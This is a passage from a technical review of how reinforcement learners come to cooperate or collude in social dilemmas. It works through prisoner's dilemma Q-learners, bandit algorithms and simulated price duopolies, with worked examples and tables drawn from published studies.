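| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 420 ± 35 | Apples left on the map | 0.9 | 23.7 |
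| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 338 ± 29 | Apples left on the map | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 342 ± 17 | Apples left on the map | 1.4 | 17.8 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 970 ± 90 | River tiles cleaned | 9.3 | 109.5 |
| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 726 ± 9 | Gold mined | 298 | 522 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 398 ± 1 | Blue mushrooms eaten | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 505 ± 18 | Tokens received as gifts | 0.03 | 28.4 |
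| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 ± 40 | 227 ± 17 | "Cooperate" tokens collected | 58.7 | 73.7 |

Agents trained on individual reward earned less than agents trained on common reward in all nine games. They came closest in the Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, with 63 per cent of the common-reward return, followed by Coop Mining with 61 per cent and Mushrooms with 58 per cent. The Coop Mining result makes sense because an agent earns more by helping to mine gold than by mining a piece of iron. The Arena result is weaker evidence of partial cooperation, because two defectors still earn 1 each when they meet and the return also depends on how often the agents meet.

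The Coins figures suggest that the agents with individual rewards were competent collectors, and that their lower joint return came from taking each other's coins. A coin of the agent's own colour adds 1 to the joint return, and a coin of the other colour subtracts 1 once the other agent's penalty is included. If the returns and the coin counts are on the same scale, a return of 39 with 101 own-colour coins implies about 62 coins of the wrong colour. That makes roughly 163 coins in all, almost the same as under the common reward.

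Guo and colleagues also tried intermediate rewards, in which an agent values a reward to another agent at a fraction w of a reward to itself. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating changes the agent's reward by −1 + 3w, so cooperating gives a higher reward once w exceeds 1/3. Coins has the same threshold, because taking the other agent's coin is worth 1 − 2w and leaving it for its owner is worth w. The results fit this well. The return was 93 at w = 0.25 and 162 at w = 0.5, compared with 164 with a fully common reward.

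In Clean Up, agents earned the highest return, 1,780, at w = 0.5, compared with 970 under a common reward. A common reward, which all seven agents share equally, removes the conflict of interest but makes learning harder. Each agent struggles to tell which of its own actions helped, and it can collect reward while others do the work.

To check that the games were dilemmas, the researchers mixed policies trained under the two rewards and compared their returns. Clean Up, Coop Mining and the Arena showed mainly greed. The others showed fear, and in those games cooperators did better than defectors when everyone else cooperated. That is odd for Coins, because an agent facing a cooperator should gain by taking coins of both colours. The defecting policies had learned among other defectors and may not have been good at exploiting cooperators, so the check can understate greed.

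### When "independent" agents share a network

The main *SocialJax* runs, like those in StarCraft, used one network for all agents. Each agent's experience therefore changes its partners' behaviour as well as its own, so the agents are independent learners only in a loose sense. Sharing a network might itself make agents cooperate.

The prisoner's dilemma suggests otherwise. If both players use the same policy and cooperate with probability p, each earns 1 − p + 3p = 1 + 2p on average, so both would do best at p = 1. But PPO does not follow the gradient of 1 + 2p, because it compares each player's own cooperation with its own defection while treating the partner's choice as given, and cooperating always earns 1 less. Updates from both players' data therefore push the shared p down. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found essentially the same learning curves with shared and separate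 networks.

In StarCraft, sharing matters a great deal for a different reason, because it trains one policy on all the agents' experience. When Yu and colleagues gave each agent its own networks, the win rate fell from 88.3 to 11.4 per cent on 6h_vs_8z and from 90.6 to 13.0 per cent on MMM2, another hard map. It barely changed on the easy map 2s3z. They ran this test with MAPPO, so it is only indirect evidence about independent PPO, but the published win rates probably overstate what fully separate learners would achieve on hard maps.

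### Failures that remain when interests coincide

A shared reward does not guarantee a good result either. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the number in the corresponding cell of the payoff table.

| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
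| Agent 2: second action | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: third action | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents receive the same reward, which is highest, at 11, when both choose the first action. But they start out choosing at random, and against a random partner the first action is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, to agent 1, while the third is worth about 3.7. Agent 1 learns to avoid the first action, and agent 2 does the same, so neither gives the other a reason to return to it. Over 50 runs, the agents settled on the third action and a reward of 5. A central critic did not help. It learned that the best pair of actions was worth 11, but each agent's policy still improved only against what its partner was currently doing.

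The same thing happened in Move Box, where two agents must push a heavy box together to a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100. Both kinds of critic led the agents to the near target. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that independent PPO failed in a version of Stag Hunt with a shared reward and a penalty for hunting alone. They suggest that it avoids this failure in StarCraft because a battle breaks one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

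Even a team that does well may have learned habits that work only among its own members. Researchers test for this by comparing how agents score with their training partners and with agents from separate training runs. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tried to close the gap between the two scores by rewarding independent PPO for more random behaviour during training, which should discourage arbitrary conventions. In a card game, the gap remained at every setting. In OvercookedV2, a cooperative cooking game, the gap eventually closed, but only after the added randomness had substantially lowered agents' scores with their training partners.

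## Q-learners with one period of memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Tabular Q-learners that remember one round of the prisoner's dilemma sometimes learn to punish each other's defections, whereas the two copies of PPO always defected. In the most favourable simulations, nearly every pair ends up cooperating, even though each player receives only its own payoff and would earn more in any single round by defecting.

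### Policies that are best replies to themselves

A player with one period of memory has four states, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These are CC, CD, DC and DD, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and the player's own move comes first.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all 16 deterministic policies. In their model, the players take turns learning the best reply to the other's policy, which is held fixed during that turn. When both players use a policy that is the best reply to itself, its values are a fixed point of the learning equation, so the Q-learning update no longer changes them on average. Only the three equilibrium policies named earlier are best replies to themselves. The table also includes two that are not, and its thresholds are for the standard game (R =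 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1).

| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | For every γ |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | If γ > 1/3 |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | If γ > 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | No, apart from a tie at γ = 1/3 |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | No |

Tit-for-tat fails. A partner playing tit-for-tat copies the player's last move, so the player's prospects depend only on its own last move. CC and CD are therefore equivalent for the player, because in both it has just cooperated and the partner will cooperate next. The same move must be best in both states, but tit-for-tat cooperates after CC and defects after CD.

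With γ = 0.9, cooperating from then on is worth 30 in either state. Defecting and then continuing with tit-for-tat makes the players take turns exploiting each other, which is worth about 21. The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore to always cooperate, but the best reply to that is to always defect, at which point learning stops.

### When Pavlov is an equilibrium

Suppose both players use Pavlov and have just cooperated. A player that keeps to the policy earns R in every round. If it defects once and then returns to Pavlov, it earns T in the round of the defection. The two moves differed, so both players defect in the next round and it earns P. Those moves matched, so both cooperate again and it earns R from then on. From the third round the payoffs are the same either way, and cooperating is better when

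R + γR > T + γP, which gives γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In the standard game the threshold is 1/2. In general, it is below 1 only if T + P < 2R, so when the temptation payoff T is large enough, Pavlov is not an equilibrium however patient the players are.

After DD the partner is also about to cooperate, so the calculation is the same. After CD or DC the partner is about to defect, and defecting is better at any γ because it earns P instead of S and restores cooperation a round sooner. If no single departure from Pavlov raises a player's discounted payoff, no series of departures does. A player with a longer memory could not do better, since Pavlov responds only to the last round.

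Pavlov punishes defection only mildly. With γ = 0.9, defecting once against Pavlov is worth 4 + 0.9 + 24.3 = 29.2, compared with 30 for cooperating. The same defection is worth only 13 against grim trigger. A learner therefore needs fairly accurate estimates to learn that defecting against Pavlov is worse than cooperating.

But two players using Pavlov recover quickly from mistakes, because a stray defection usually interrupts mutual cooperation for only two rounds. If each player departs from the strategy in one round out of twenty, mutual cooperation still occurs in about 82 per cent of rounds, compared with 2.5 per cent under grim trigger.

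Grim trigger also makes it hard for a learner to find out what defection is worth. Usui and Ueda ran a Q-learner against a partner with this policy in a game with R = 4, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1. With γ = 0.2, the best reply is always to defect, but the learner adopted grim trigger itself. Its partner never cooperated again after the first defection, so the learner had only one chance to update its estimate of the value of defecting after mutual cooperation. At their learning rate of 0.2, one update raises that estimate from 0 to 1.2, while the true value is 6.25. When the researchers made the partner err in 1 per cent of rounds, the learner returned to mutual cooperation often enough to learn that defecting gave a higher return.

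### From defection to Pavlov through optimistic values

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners can reach Pavlov even if they start out always defecting. (The paper gives the Pavlov condition derived above and then repeats it with T − P in the numerator. That must be a slip, because the resulting fraction always exceeds 1.)

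Their main example has R = 3.6, S = 1.8, T = 3.8, P = 2 and γ = 0.6. This is a mild dilemma because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the partner's by 1.8. That ratio is 1/9, compared with 1/3 in the standard game, and the threshold on γ for Pavlov is only 1/8.

The first proof assumes no exploration. It relies on optimistic initial values, which are estimates set higher than the players' current behaviour can deliver. Whatever a player does then turns out worse than expected, and its estimate falls until an untried alternative looks better. Three amounts matter in the example:

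- Permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5.
- Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, is worth 6.5.
- Permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9.

The proof requires Q(DD, C), the initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection, to lie between 5 and 6.5. Q(CC, C), the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation, must lie between 6.5 and 9 and exceed Q(DD, D). The following hypothetical values meet these conditions: Q(DD, D) = 7, Q(DD, C) = 6, Q(CC, D) = 8.5 and Q(CC, C) = 8. With these values and a learning rate of 0.1, learning proceeds as follows.

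| Policy | Play | Estimates that change | End of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Mutual defection | Q(DD, D) falls from 7 towards 5 | After 17 rounds it drops below Q(DD, C) = 6 |
| Lose-shift | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection in turn | Q(CC, D) falls from 8.5 towards 6.5, and Q(DD, C) rises | After 4 more rounds Q(CC, D) drops below Q(CC, C) = 8 |
| Pavlov | Mutual cooperation | Q(CC, C) rises from 8 towards 9 | None |

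If Q(DD, C) started below 5, defecting would never look worse than cooperating, and the players would defect forever. If Q(CC, C) started below 6.5, the estimate for defecting would never drop below it, and the players would keep alternating. If Q(CC, C) started above 9, it would fall once the players began to cooperate, and they would soon defect again. Keeping Q(DD, D) below Q(CC, C) stops them from slipping back into permanent defection while they alternate. Bertrand and colleagues show runs that break part of this assumption, and in those runs the players did not reach Pavlov.

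Few experimenters would choose initial values that satisfy these inequalities, but a period of random play has a similar effect, and Bertrand and colleagues recommend it as a practical substitute. A random partner cooperates half the time, so an agent trained against one learns higher value estimates than mutual defection can sustain. In this game, the estimates are 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. These values violate two of the inequalities, but applying the update rule to them at a learning rate of 0.1 still leads to Pavlov. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary for this outcome, and an experiment that begins with heavy exploration may produce optimistic learners by accident.

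### Adding exploration and neural networks

A second theorem covers players that explore. If the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε are small enough, the players reach Pavlov or lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. One update can change an estimate by at most α(T − S)/(1 − γ), so when α is small, a few exploratory moves can't change which action has the higher estimate. The rest of the proof bounds the probability of more than a few such moves.

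That limit is very loose. It requires ε to be below about four in a million to rule out exploratory moves during the first 17 rounds of the example, but even at ε = 0.01 the chance of no such move is 71 per cent. The theorem also counts lose-shift as cooperative, even though two players using it defect in every second round. It covers only whether players reach these policies, not how long they keep them while exploring.

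In simulations of 2,000 rounds, repeated 100 times at each setting, cooperation was more likely with lower learning and exploration rates. It disappeared at an exploration rate of ε = 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues say this is because Pavlov is no longer a fixed point at that rate, but by their own formula it remains one in this game until ε reaches about 0.25. It is more likely that frequent exploration disrupted learning before the agents reached Pavlov.

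They also trained a deep Q-network, first against a random partner and then against itself, while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. In five runs, it moved from always defecting to Pavlov. It first learned to cooperate after CD, then after DD and CC, and returned to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000. Neural networks can therefore reach Pavlov without following the steps in the proof, though five runs are too few to show how often they will.

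### Two players with one Q-table

The main limit of these theorems is that both players act from the same Q-table, updated from the first player's experience. After CC or DD, the two players are in the same state and look up the same entries, so without exploration they make the same move. They start from DD, so they never leave these two states, and the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator (T) and cooperating against a defector (S) never occur.

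The bounds on the initial values therefore contain only R, P and γ. The proof without exploration would work just as well if T were so high that Pavlov was not an equilibrium. It shows that learners come to prefer mutual cooperation if their partner always makes the same move as they do. It does not show that punishment deters them from defecting. Deterrence plays a role only with exploration, when a player sometimes defects alone and sees what follows. PPO agents that share a network differ because they choose moves at random from the same probabilities, so one often defects while the other cooperates.

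Players with separate tables may not switch to cooperation in the same round. In the example, if the partner still always defects, cooperating after DD is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, compared with 5 for defecting. The player that switches first therefore tends to learn that defecting was better. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table "currently crucial" to their proofs and leave separate learners to future work.

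### How often separate learners cooperate

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, simulated two learners, each with its own table. They used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that values the next state by the agent's average behaviour there, including exploration, whereas Q-learning assumes the best action. Their payoffs were R = 1 and P = 0, with either T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 or T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. They set ε to 0.1, so an agent departs from its preferred move in 5 per cent of rounds.

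In a simulation with γ = 0.98, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 1,000 pairs of agents started from random Q-values, and by the end they almost always cooperated. So separate learners can learn to cooperate without a shared Q-table or carefully chosen initial values.

Exploration makes Pavlov harder to sustain as an equilibrium. In the standard game, Barfuss and Meylahn's condition becomes γ > 1/(2(1 − ε)²). The threshold rises from 0.5 without exploration to 0.62 at ε = 0.1 and 0.78 at ε = 0.2. Above about ε = 0.29, no discount factor is high enough. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium throughout.

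How often learners reach Pavlov depends on the size of their updates and on chance variation in the rounds they sample.

| How the agents learn | Share of starting points that lead to Pavlov |
|---|---|
| Full updates (α = 1), no noise | At most 1/64 |
| Small updates, no noise | At most 40–50 per cent |
| Updates from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, with noise | Over 80 per cent |

With full updates and no noise, each agent switches directly to its best reply to the other's current policy. *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One in Symmetric Two-Player, Two-Action Games* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2022) develops a method for tracing these switches from one pair of policies to the next, and shows that Q-learning from batches of experience follows the same path as the batches become infinitely large. The figure of 1/64 comes from this method and means that at most 4 of the 256 possible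 pairs of policies lead to Pavlov.

Their method also covers players with different policies, a case Usui and Ueda had left open. An earlier version of the paper, *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (2021), reports exactly three end points in the prisoner's dilemma, so the three symmetric equilibria are the only ones in deterministic policies. The published version adds Stag Hunt and Chicken and finds that both players using Pavlov is the only equilibrium pair possible in all three games.

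Small updates help because an agent doesn't abandon its whole policy each time its partner changes. Barfuss and Meylahn found that, without noise and with γ = 0.99, Pavlov did best when α and ε were both below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half of the starting points led to permanent defection.

The effect of noise is more surprising, since better information normally helps a learner. In the noisy runs, each agent kept its policy fixed during a batch, then updated it from what it had observed. The share of pairs playing Pavlov kept rising, while the shares playing grim trigger and permanent defection rose and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise moves learners away from those two equilibria more easily than from Pavlov, but they have not proved it.

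Their payoffs fit that explanation. With T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and γ = 0.99, and ignoring exploration, a single departure from Pavlov after mutual cooperation lowers an agent's discounted payoff by 0.49, while a single departure from permanent defection lowers it by 0.2. So it takes a smaller error in the estimates to make a defector try cooperating than to make a Pavlov player defect. In the standard game the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1, so noise may favour cooperation less there.

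Barfuss and Meylahn also varied the settings of the noisy learners. Many combinations brought nearly all pairs to Pavlov, but ε = 0.3 produced little cooperation and ε = 0.03 slowed learning. Higher learning rates sped up learning but sometimes reduced the final level of cooperation. Batch size had no consistent effect.

Cooperation also took a long time to appear. Agents that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds, and those that learned from batches needed about 100,000. At one round per hour, a million rounds would take 114 years and 100,000 would take more than 11. Barfuss and Meylahn think a well-known early experiment by Sandholm and Crites, in which two learners seldom cooperated, used too few rounds and too little exploration.

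## Learners without memory that still cooperate

A Q-learner without memory cannot play Pavlov or grim trigger, and it has only one value estimate each for cooperating and defecting. Two such learners still cooperate most of the time in some simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, traced this to a learning effect they called spontaneous coupling, in which the two agents' estimates come to move together even though the agents explore independently.

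### An estimate that goes out of date

Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken. Suppose two agents play the standard game with a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0, so each estimate tracks only the immediate payoff. Both start with estimates of 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, and neither explores at first.

Both agents defect and earn 1 per round. After n rounds their estimate for defecting is 1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ, while their estimate for cooperating is still 2 because neither has tried it. The estimate for defecting is 2.06 after six rounds and falls below 2, to 1.96, after seven. Both agents therefore switch to cooperating in the same round and earn 3 each, so their estimates for cooperating rise towards 3.

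Neither agent has learned that cooperating against a defector earns 0, because neither has ever done it. The switch also depends on the starting values. If the estimate for cooperating had started below 1, both agents would have defected forever. If only the partner's estimate had started lower, at 1.5, the first agent would have switched to cooperating alone after seven rounds and earned 0. Its estimate for cooperating would have dropped to 1.8, and it would have immediately returned to defecting.

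Now suppose that one agent, the explorer, defects at random in the second round of cooperation.

| Round | Play | Explorer's estimates (cooperate, defect) | Partner's estimates (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Both defect | 2.00, 1.96 | 2.00, 1.96 |
| 8 | Both cooperate | 2.10, 1.96 | 2.10, 1.96 |
| 9 | Only the explorer defects | 2.10, 2.16 | 1.89, 1.96 |
| 10 | Both defect | 2.10, 2.04 | 1.89, 1.86 |
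| 11 | Both cooperate | 2.19, 2.04 | 2.00, 1.86 |

In round 9 the explorer earns 4 and its partner earns 0, and both now prefer defecting. One round of mutual defection reverses both preferences, and the agents return to cooperation together. Neither agent knows what the other did, although the sequence looks like a brief punishment followed by forgiveness.

A lone defection has less effect once the estimates for cooperating are close to 3. It raises the explorer's estimate for defecting from 1.96 to 2.16 and lowers the partner's estimate for cooperating to 2.7, so both keep cooperating. But the explorer's estimate for defecting rises with each lone defection and passes 3 after seven. The explorer then defects by choice. Its partner soon does the same, and mutual defection brings the estimates for defecting back down. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulated agents repeated this kind of cycle at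 irregular intervals.

### How much exploration cooperation can survive

Over many rounds, each agent in effect compares its average payoff from cooperating with its average payoff from defecting. In the standard game, cooperating looks better only if the partner's cooperation rate is higher by more than 1/3 when the agent cooperates than when it defects. This threshold is the same cost-to-benefit ratio as in Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for reciprocity, except that here the partner's cooperation must come in the same round.

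In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) state the same condition in terms of synchronicity, the share of an agent's cooperations or defections that its partner matched in the same round. In the standard game, the share for cooperations and the share for defections must add up to more than 4/3. They also prove that if the agents' past moves are not positively correlated, defecting has the higher average payoff in every prisoner's dilemma.

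The exploration threshold follows from this condition. Suppose the two agents always share the same preference, which is sometimes for cooperating and sometimes for defecting, and each departs from it with probability ε/2. The correlation between their moves is greatest when they prefer each action half the time. The partner's cooperation rate is then higher by (1 − ε)² when the agent cooperates than when it defects. Cooperation can survive only if this difference is larger than the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit to the partner, which means

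ε < 1 − √(cost/benefit).

Banchio and Mantegazza derive the same threshold from a continuous-time approximation, in which learning steps become very small and frequent. The threshold is about 0.42 in the standard game. At or above it, the agents end up defecting whatever their starting values. Below it, some starting values lead to cooperation and others to permanent defection. (Two later passages of the paper state this condition the wrong way round.) By their formula, agents that reach the cooperative outcome at ε = 0.1 prefer cooperating about 97 per cent of the time.

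The proof assumes both agents start with the same estimates. When they don't, their paths become chaotic, though in simulations the time they spent cooperating stayed reasonably close to the formula's value.

Exploration determines how fast each estimate moves. At ε = 0.1 an agent takes its preferred action in 95 per cent of rounds, so it corrects that action's estimate 19 times as often as the other. Banchio and Mantegazza prove a more general result for any prisoner's dilemma in which both agents use the same greedy algorithm from the same starting point. Partial cooperation is then a resting point at some range of unequal learning rates for the two actions, though not necessarily at all of them.

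Less exploration does not always mean more cooperation. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, recounts a proof by Dolgopolov that as exploration shrinks towards zero, mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome for ε-greedy Q-learners, which roughly means that they spend almost all their time defecting in the very long run. Banchio and Mantegazza instead keep exploration fixed and let the learning steps shrink. A simulation has a finite number of rounds and fixed settings, so neither limit describes it exactly.

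### When players choose their own exploration rates

An owner who knew this might raise or lower their learner's exploration rate to gain an advantage. Conjeaud models that choice as a two-stage game. First, two players each pick an exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner. The learners then play each other repeatedly, and each player receives its learner's long-run average payoff.

In every equilibrium of this game, both players earn strictly more than they would from mutual defection, because either can always set its exploration rate to zero. Against a partner that explores, a learner that never explores eventually settles on defecting, while the partner still occasionally cooperates by accident. In the standard game, if the partner's exploration rate is 0.1, the non-exploring learner averages 1.15 and the partner 0.95. If neither explores, the two can end up cooperating, and both then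 average more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1. A player expecting 1 or less could therefore do better by not exploring.

The result rules out full competition, but it doesn't guarantee much cooperation, since any average above 1 satisfies it. In Conjeaud's simulations of a prisoner's dilemma and a price duopoly, players tended to choose more exploration than was good for their joint payoff, which weakened cooperation but didn't end it. A learner that explores more discovers sooner that defecting is profitable, and it can exploit a slower partner until the partner catches up.

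### Bandit learners, symmetry and noise

Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. Douglas and colleagues study ones that keep no record of the partner and value each action by its average payoff over all past rounds. The researchers count two agents as colluding only if, from some round on, cooperating always has the higher average payoff for both.

Two ε-greedy bandits with a constant ε never collude by this definition. The cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza found would not count as collusion either, because the preference for cooperating never becomes permanent. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

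An explore-then-commit bandit chooses at random for a set number of rounds and then sticks with the action that had the better average. After a single random round, two such bandits have a 25 per cent chance of both committing to cooperation, because both must cooperate in that round. The chance falls exponentially as the random phase gets longer, because their independent choices become less correlated on average. In the standard game, it falls by about 5 per cent with each additional round, according to the researchers' approximation.

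More exploration can have the opposite effect if it fades gradually. While both agents prefer defecting and explore less and less, their average payoff from defecting falls towards P. When S is 0, an agent's average payoff from cooperating is R times the share of those rounds in which its partner also cooperated. That share is about one quarter when exploration fades slowly. If R/4 is greater than P, defecting eventually has the lower average, and both agents tend to switch to cooperating. Early competition then leads to later cooperation, as in the example with seven rounds of defection. In the standard game R/4 is 0.75 and P is 1, so defection is more likely.

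Deterministic bandits make no random choices. The best-known family, upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, adds a bonus to each action's average payoff, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. Two copies of the same deterministic bandit always end up cooperating. Once their histories match, they make the same move in every round, so they compare only the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) with the payoff for mutual defection (P). The Q-learners that shared one table learned to cooperate for the same reason.

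Hansen, Misra and Pai found high prices among UCB sellers in 2021. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) explain that when profits have no noise, the two sellers' internal states coincide after two rounds. From then on, neither seller can observe what undercutting would earn.

Real sellers are unlikely to be identical, so Douglas and colleagues tested two kinds of asymmetry. When the agents had different exploration bonuses, 41.3 per cent of 73,000 runs ended in collusion. When one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7 per cent of 71,000 runs did. Collusion therefore does not require exact symmetry, but without it the outcome is hard to predict, because small changes in the payoffs or bonuses could reverse it.

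Noise in demand also weakened the effect. In a market with 100 prices from 0 to 10 and a Nash price of 3, UCB sellers learned to charge the highest price when demand had no noise. With noise, they generally charged less than explore-then-commit sellers.

### Sellers with the wrong model of their rivals

Correlated prices can also mislead sellers that estimate demand instead of keeping a value for each action. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) studies two sellers that care only about the current period's profit. A seller that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells 1 − p + 0.7p′ units. With no costs, the Nash price is 0.77 and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.67.

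Each seller considers two models of its rival. In one, the rival's price is constant, and in the other, it is a linear function of the seller's own price. The linear model is wrong, because the rival sets its price without seeing the seller's. The seller estimates both models from past prices, gives more weight to the one that has brought higher profits, and adds a small random amount to the price it calculates.

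If each seller gives every past period equal weight, prices converge to the Nash price with probability 1. If sellers give recent periods more weight, prices stay near the Nash price for long stretches, but both sellers repeatedly jump to almost 1.67 within a few periods. These episodes begin when the sellers' independent random price changes coincide. Each seller then infers that its rival follows its price, so it charges more, and the joint increase seems to confirm the inference. A seller that believes its rival matches its price exactly expects to sell 1 − 0.3p at price p, which makes 1.67 its best price.

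Once prices stop rising, only the independent random changes remain, so the estimated link disappears and the sellers cut their prices one after the other. This looks like a cartel followed by a price war, although neither seller is patient enough to be deterred by future losses. The episodes become exponentially rarer as sellers give less weight to recent data, and they do not occur if both sellers use only the constant-price model.

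Leaving the rival's price out of the demand estimate altogether can have a more lasting effect. In a model by Baek and colleagues, sellers set random prices for a while, then repeatedly fit a demand curve to their own prices and sales and charge the price that looks most profitable. If the rival's price tends to rise with the seller's own, customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, so the seller charges too much.

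The sellers choose their random prices independently, but their prices can become correlated once they start to optimise. Baek and colleagues prove that, given enough time, prices end up above the Nash price if the sellers first explore similar price ranges on the same side of it. In the limiting case of very little variation and unlimited time, sellers that start from the same average price, below the Nash price, reach the monopoly price. Prices above the Nash price also appeared in simulations calibrated to Greater Boston's rental market.

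*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that ignore their rivals' prices, which it calls oblivious. Prices converge to the Nash price if these sellers keep experimenting, but can settle anywhere in a continuous range if they experiment less and less over time. In simulations of the second case, prices tended to settle above the Nash price when both sellers experimented on the same schedule, and close to it when one experimented much more than the other.

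Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers have no reason to stay oblivious to their rivals' prices, because a seller that includes those prices in its demand model earns more whatever the others do. This argument partly depends on the prediction that oblivious sellers will keep exploring heavily to avoid learning less than their rivals. Two oblivious sellers that both explore less and less over time could still earn more than they would at the Nash price, though neither could count on it.

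### Updating every action at once

Spontaneous coupling depends on the agent ceasing to correct one of its estimates. In synchronous updating, the agent corrects its estimate for every action after each round, using what that action would have earned against the partner's actual move.

In the example with γ = 0, mutual defection now lowers both estimates. The estimate for defecting falls from 3 towards 1 and the estimate for cooperating falls from 2 towards 0, so defecting stays exactly 1 ahead in every round. If the agents started out preferring to cooperate, the gap would still move towards 1 in favour of defecting, because defecting would have earned 1 more whichever move the other agent made.

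Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated two sellers that each chose among 100 possible prices, with the cheaper seller serving the whole market. Q-learners that updated their estimate only for the price they had charged settled on prices above the competitive level, while those that updated their estimates for every price reached competitive prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that an agent learns the dominant action if its estimates for all actions move at the same rate. This holds in any game where every player has a dominant action, whatever algorithms the others use. They extend the result to pricing games without a dominant action, provided every seller learns this way and explores only a little.

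A seller has to know what it would have sold at prices it didn't charge, which is difficult in practice. Conjeaud reports a finding by Asker and colleagues that simply knowing that demand falls as price rises was enough to reduce collusion substantially.

### Avoiding dominated actions and keeping regret low

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a broader class of learners that stay competitive. They call an action δ-dominated at a given time if some single alternative would have earned strictly more in all but a share δ of the rounds so far. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for any chosen share of rounds, however small, there is some δ above zero such that the agent plays δ-dominated actions in less than that share of any long enough run, whatever the other players do.

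In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would have earned more in every past round, so a domination-avoiding agent almost never cooperates. In other games, agents rule out actions in stages. Each agent first abandons any action for which a single alternative earns more no matter what its rivals do. It then abandons actions that were good only against those its rivals have abandoned. In a standard duopoly model with a grid of prices, only prices within two grid steps of the Nash price remain.

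Low external regret is a weaker requirement. External regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the rivals' moves unchanged. An agent minimises it if the average regret per round shrinks to zero or below. This also forces defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because each cooperation adds 1 to the regret. UCB bandits can still cooperate with each other, because their guarantee of low regret against fixed payoffs does not cover a partner that is also learning.

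In pricing games, however, sellers can have no external regret and still charge very high prices. Nisan and Zerah prove this for a market in which every customer buys from one of two sellers and the Nash price is 2. In a hypothetical case that illustrates their construction, both sellers charge the same price in every round, which is 10 in 100 rounds out of 101 and 1,000 in the remaining round. They split the market, so each earns 5 when the price is 10 and 500 when it is 1,000, an average of 9.90 per round.

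A seller that always charged 8 would undercut its rival in every round but earn only about 7.1. One that always charged 993 would win nearly all the customers in the special round and almost none in the others, for an average of about 9.8. No fixed price earns more than 9.90, so neither seller has any external regret. Each could earn more by undercutting separately at each of the two prices, but external regret measures only the gain from using a single price in all rounds. Internal regret measures whether a seller would have earned more by replacing one particular action with another, and agents that minimise it are domination-avoiding.

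Several common algorithms also qualify, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have earned more, and EXP3, its bandit version. They still qualify when a separate copy runs for each possible set of last-round prices, so memory alone does not make collusion possible.

The Q-learners in the example above cooperated without foresight, with γ = 0 and no states. They kept choosing a dominated action because they had no up-to-date estimate of what the alternative would earn. Nisan and Zerah attribute Q-learning's ability to collude to foresight, because an agent that values future profits may accept a lower profit now to reach a better state, but the example shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Q-learning sellers that remember past prices and value future profits could end up with high prices for either reason.

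## Two Q-learning sellers in a simulated price duopoly

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on pricing algorithms. Two Q-learners with memory and foresight set prices in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. They ended up with about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned, although each was rewarded only for its own profit and the two could not communicate.

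### The market

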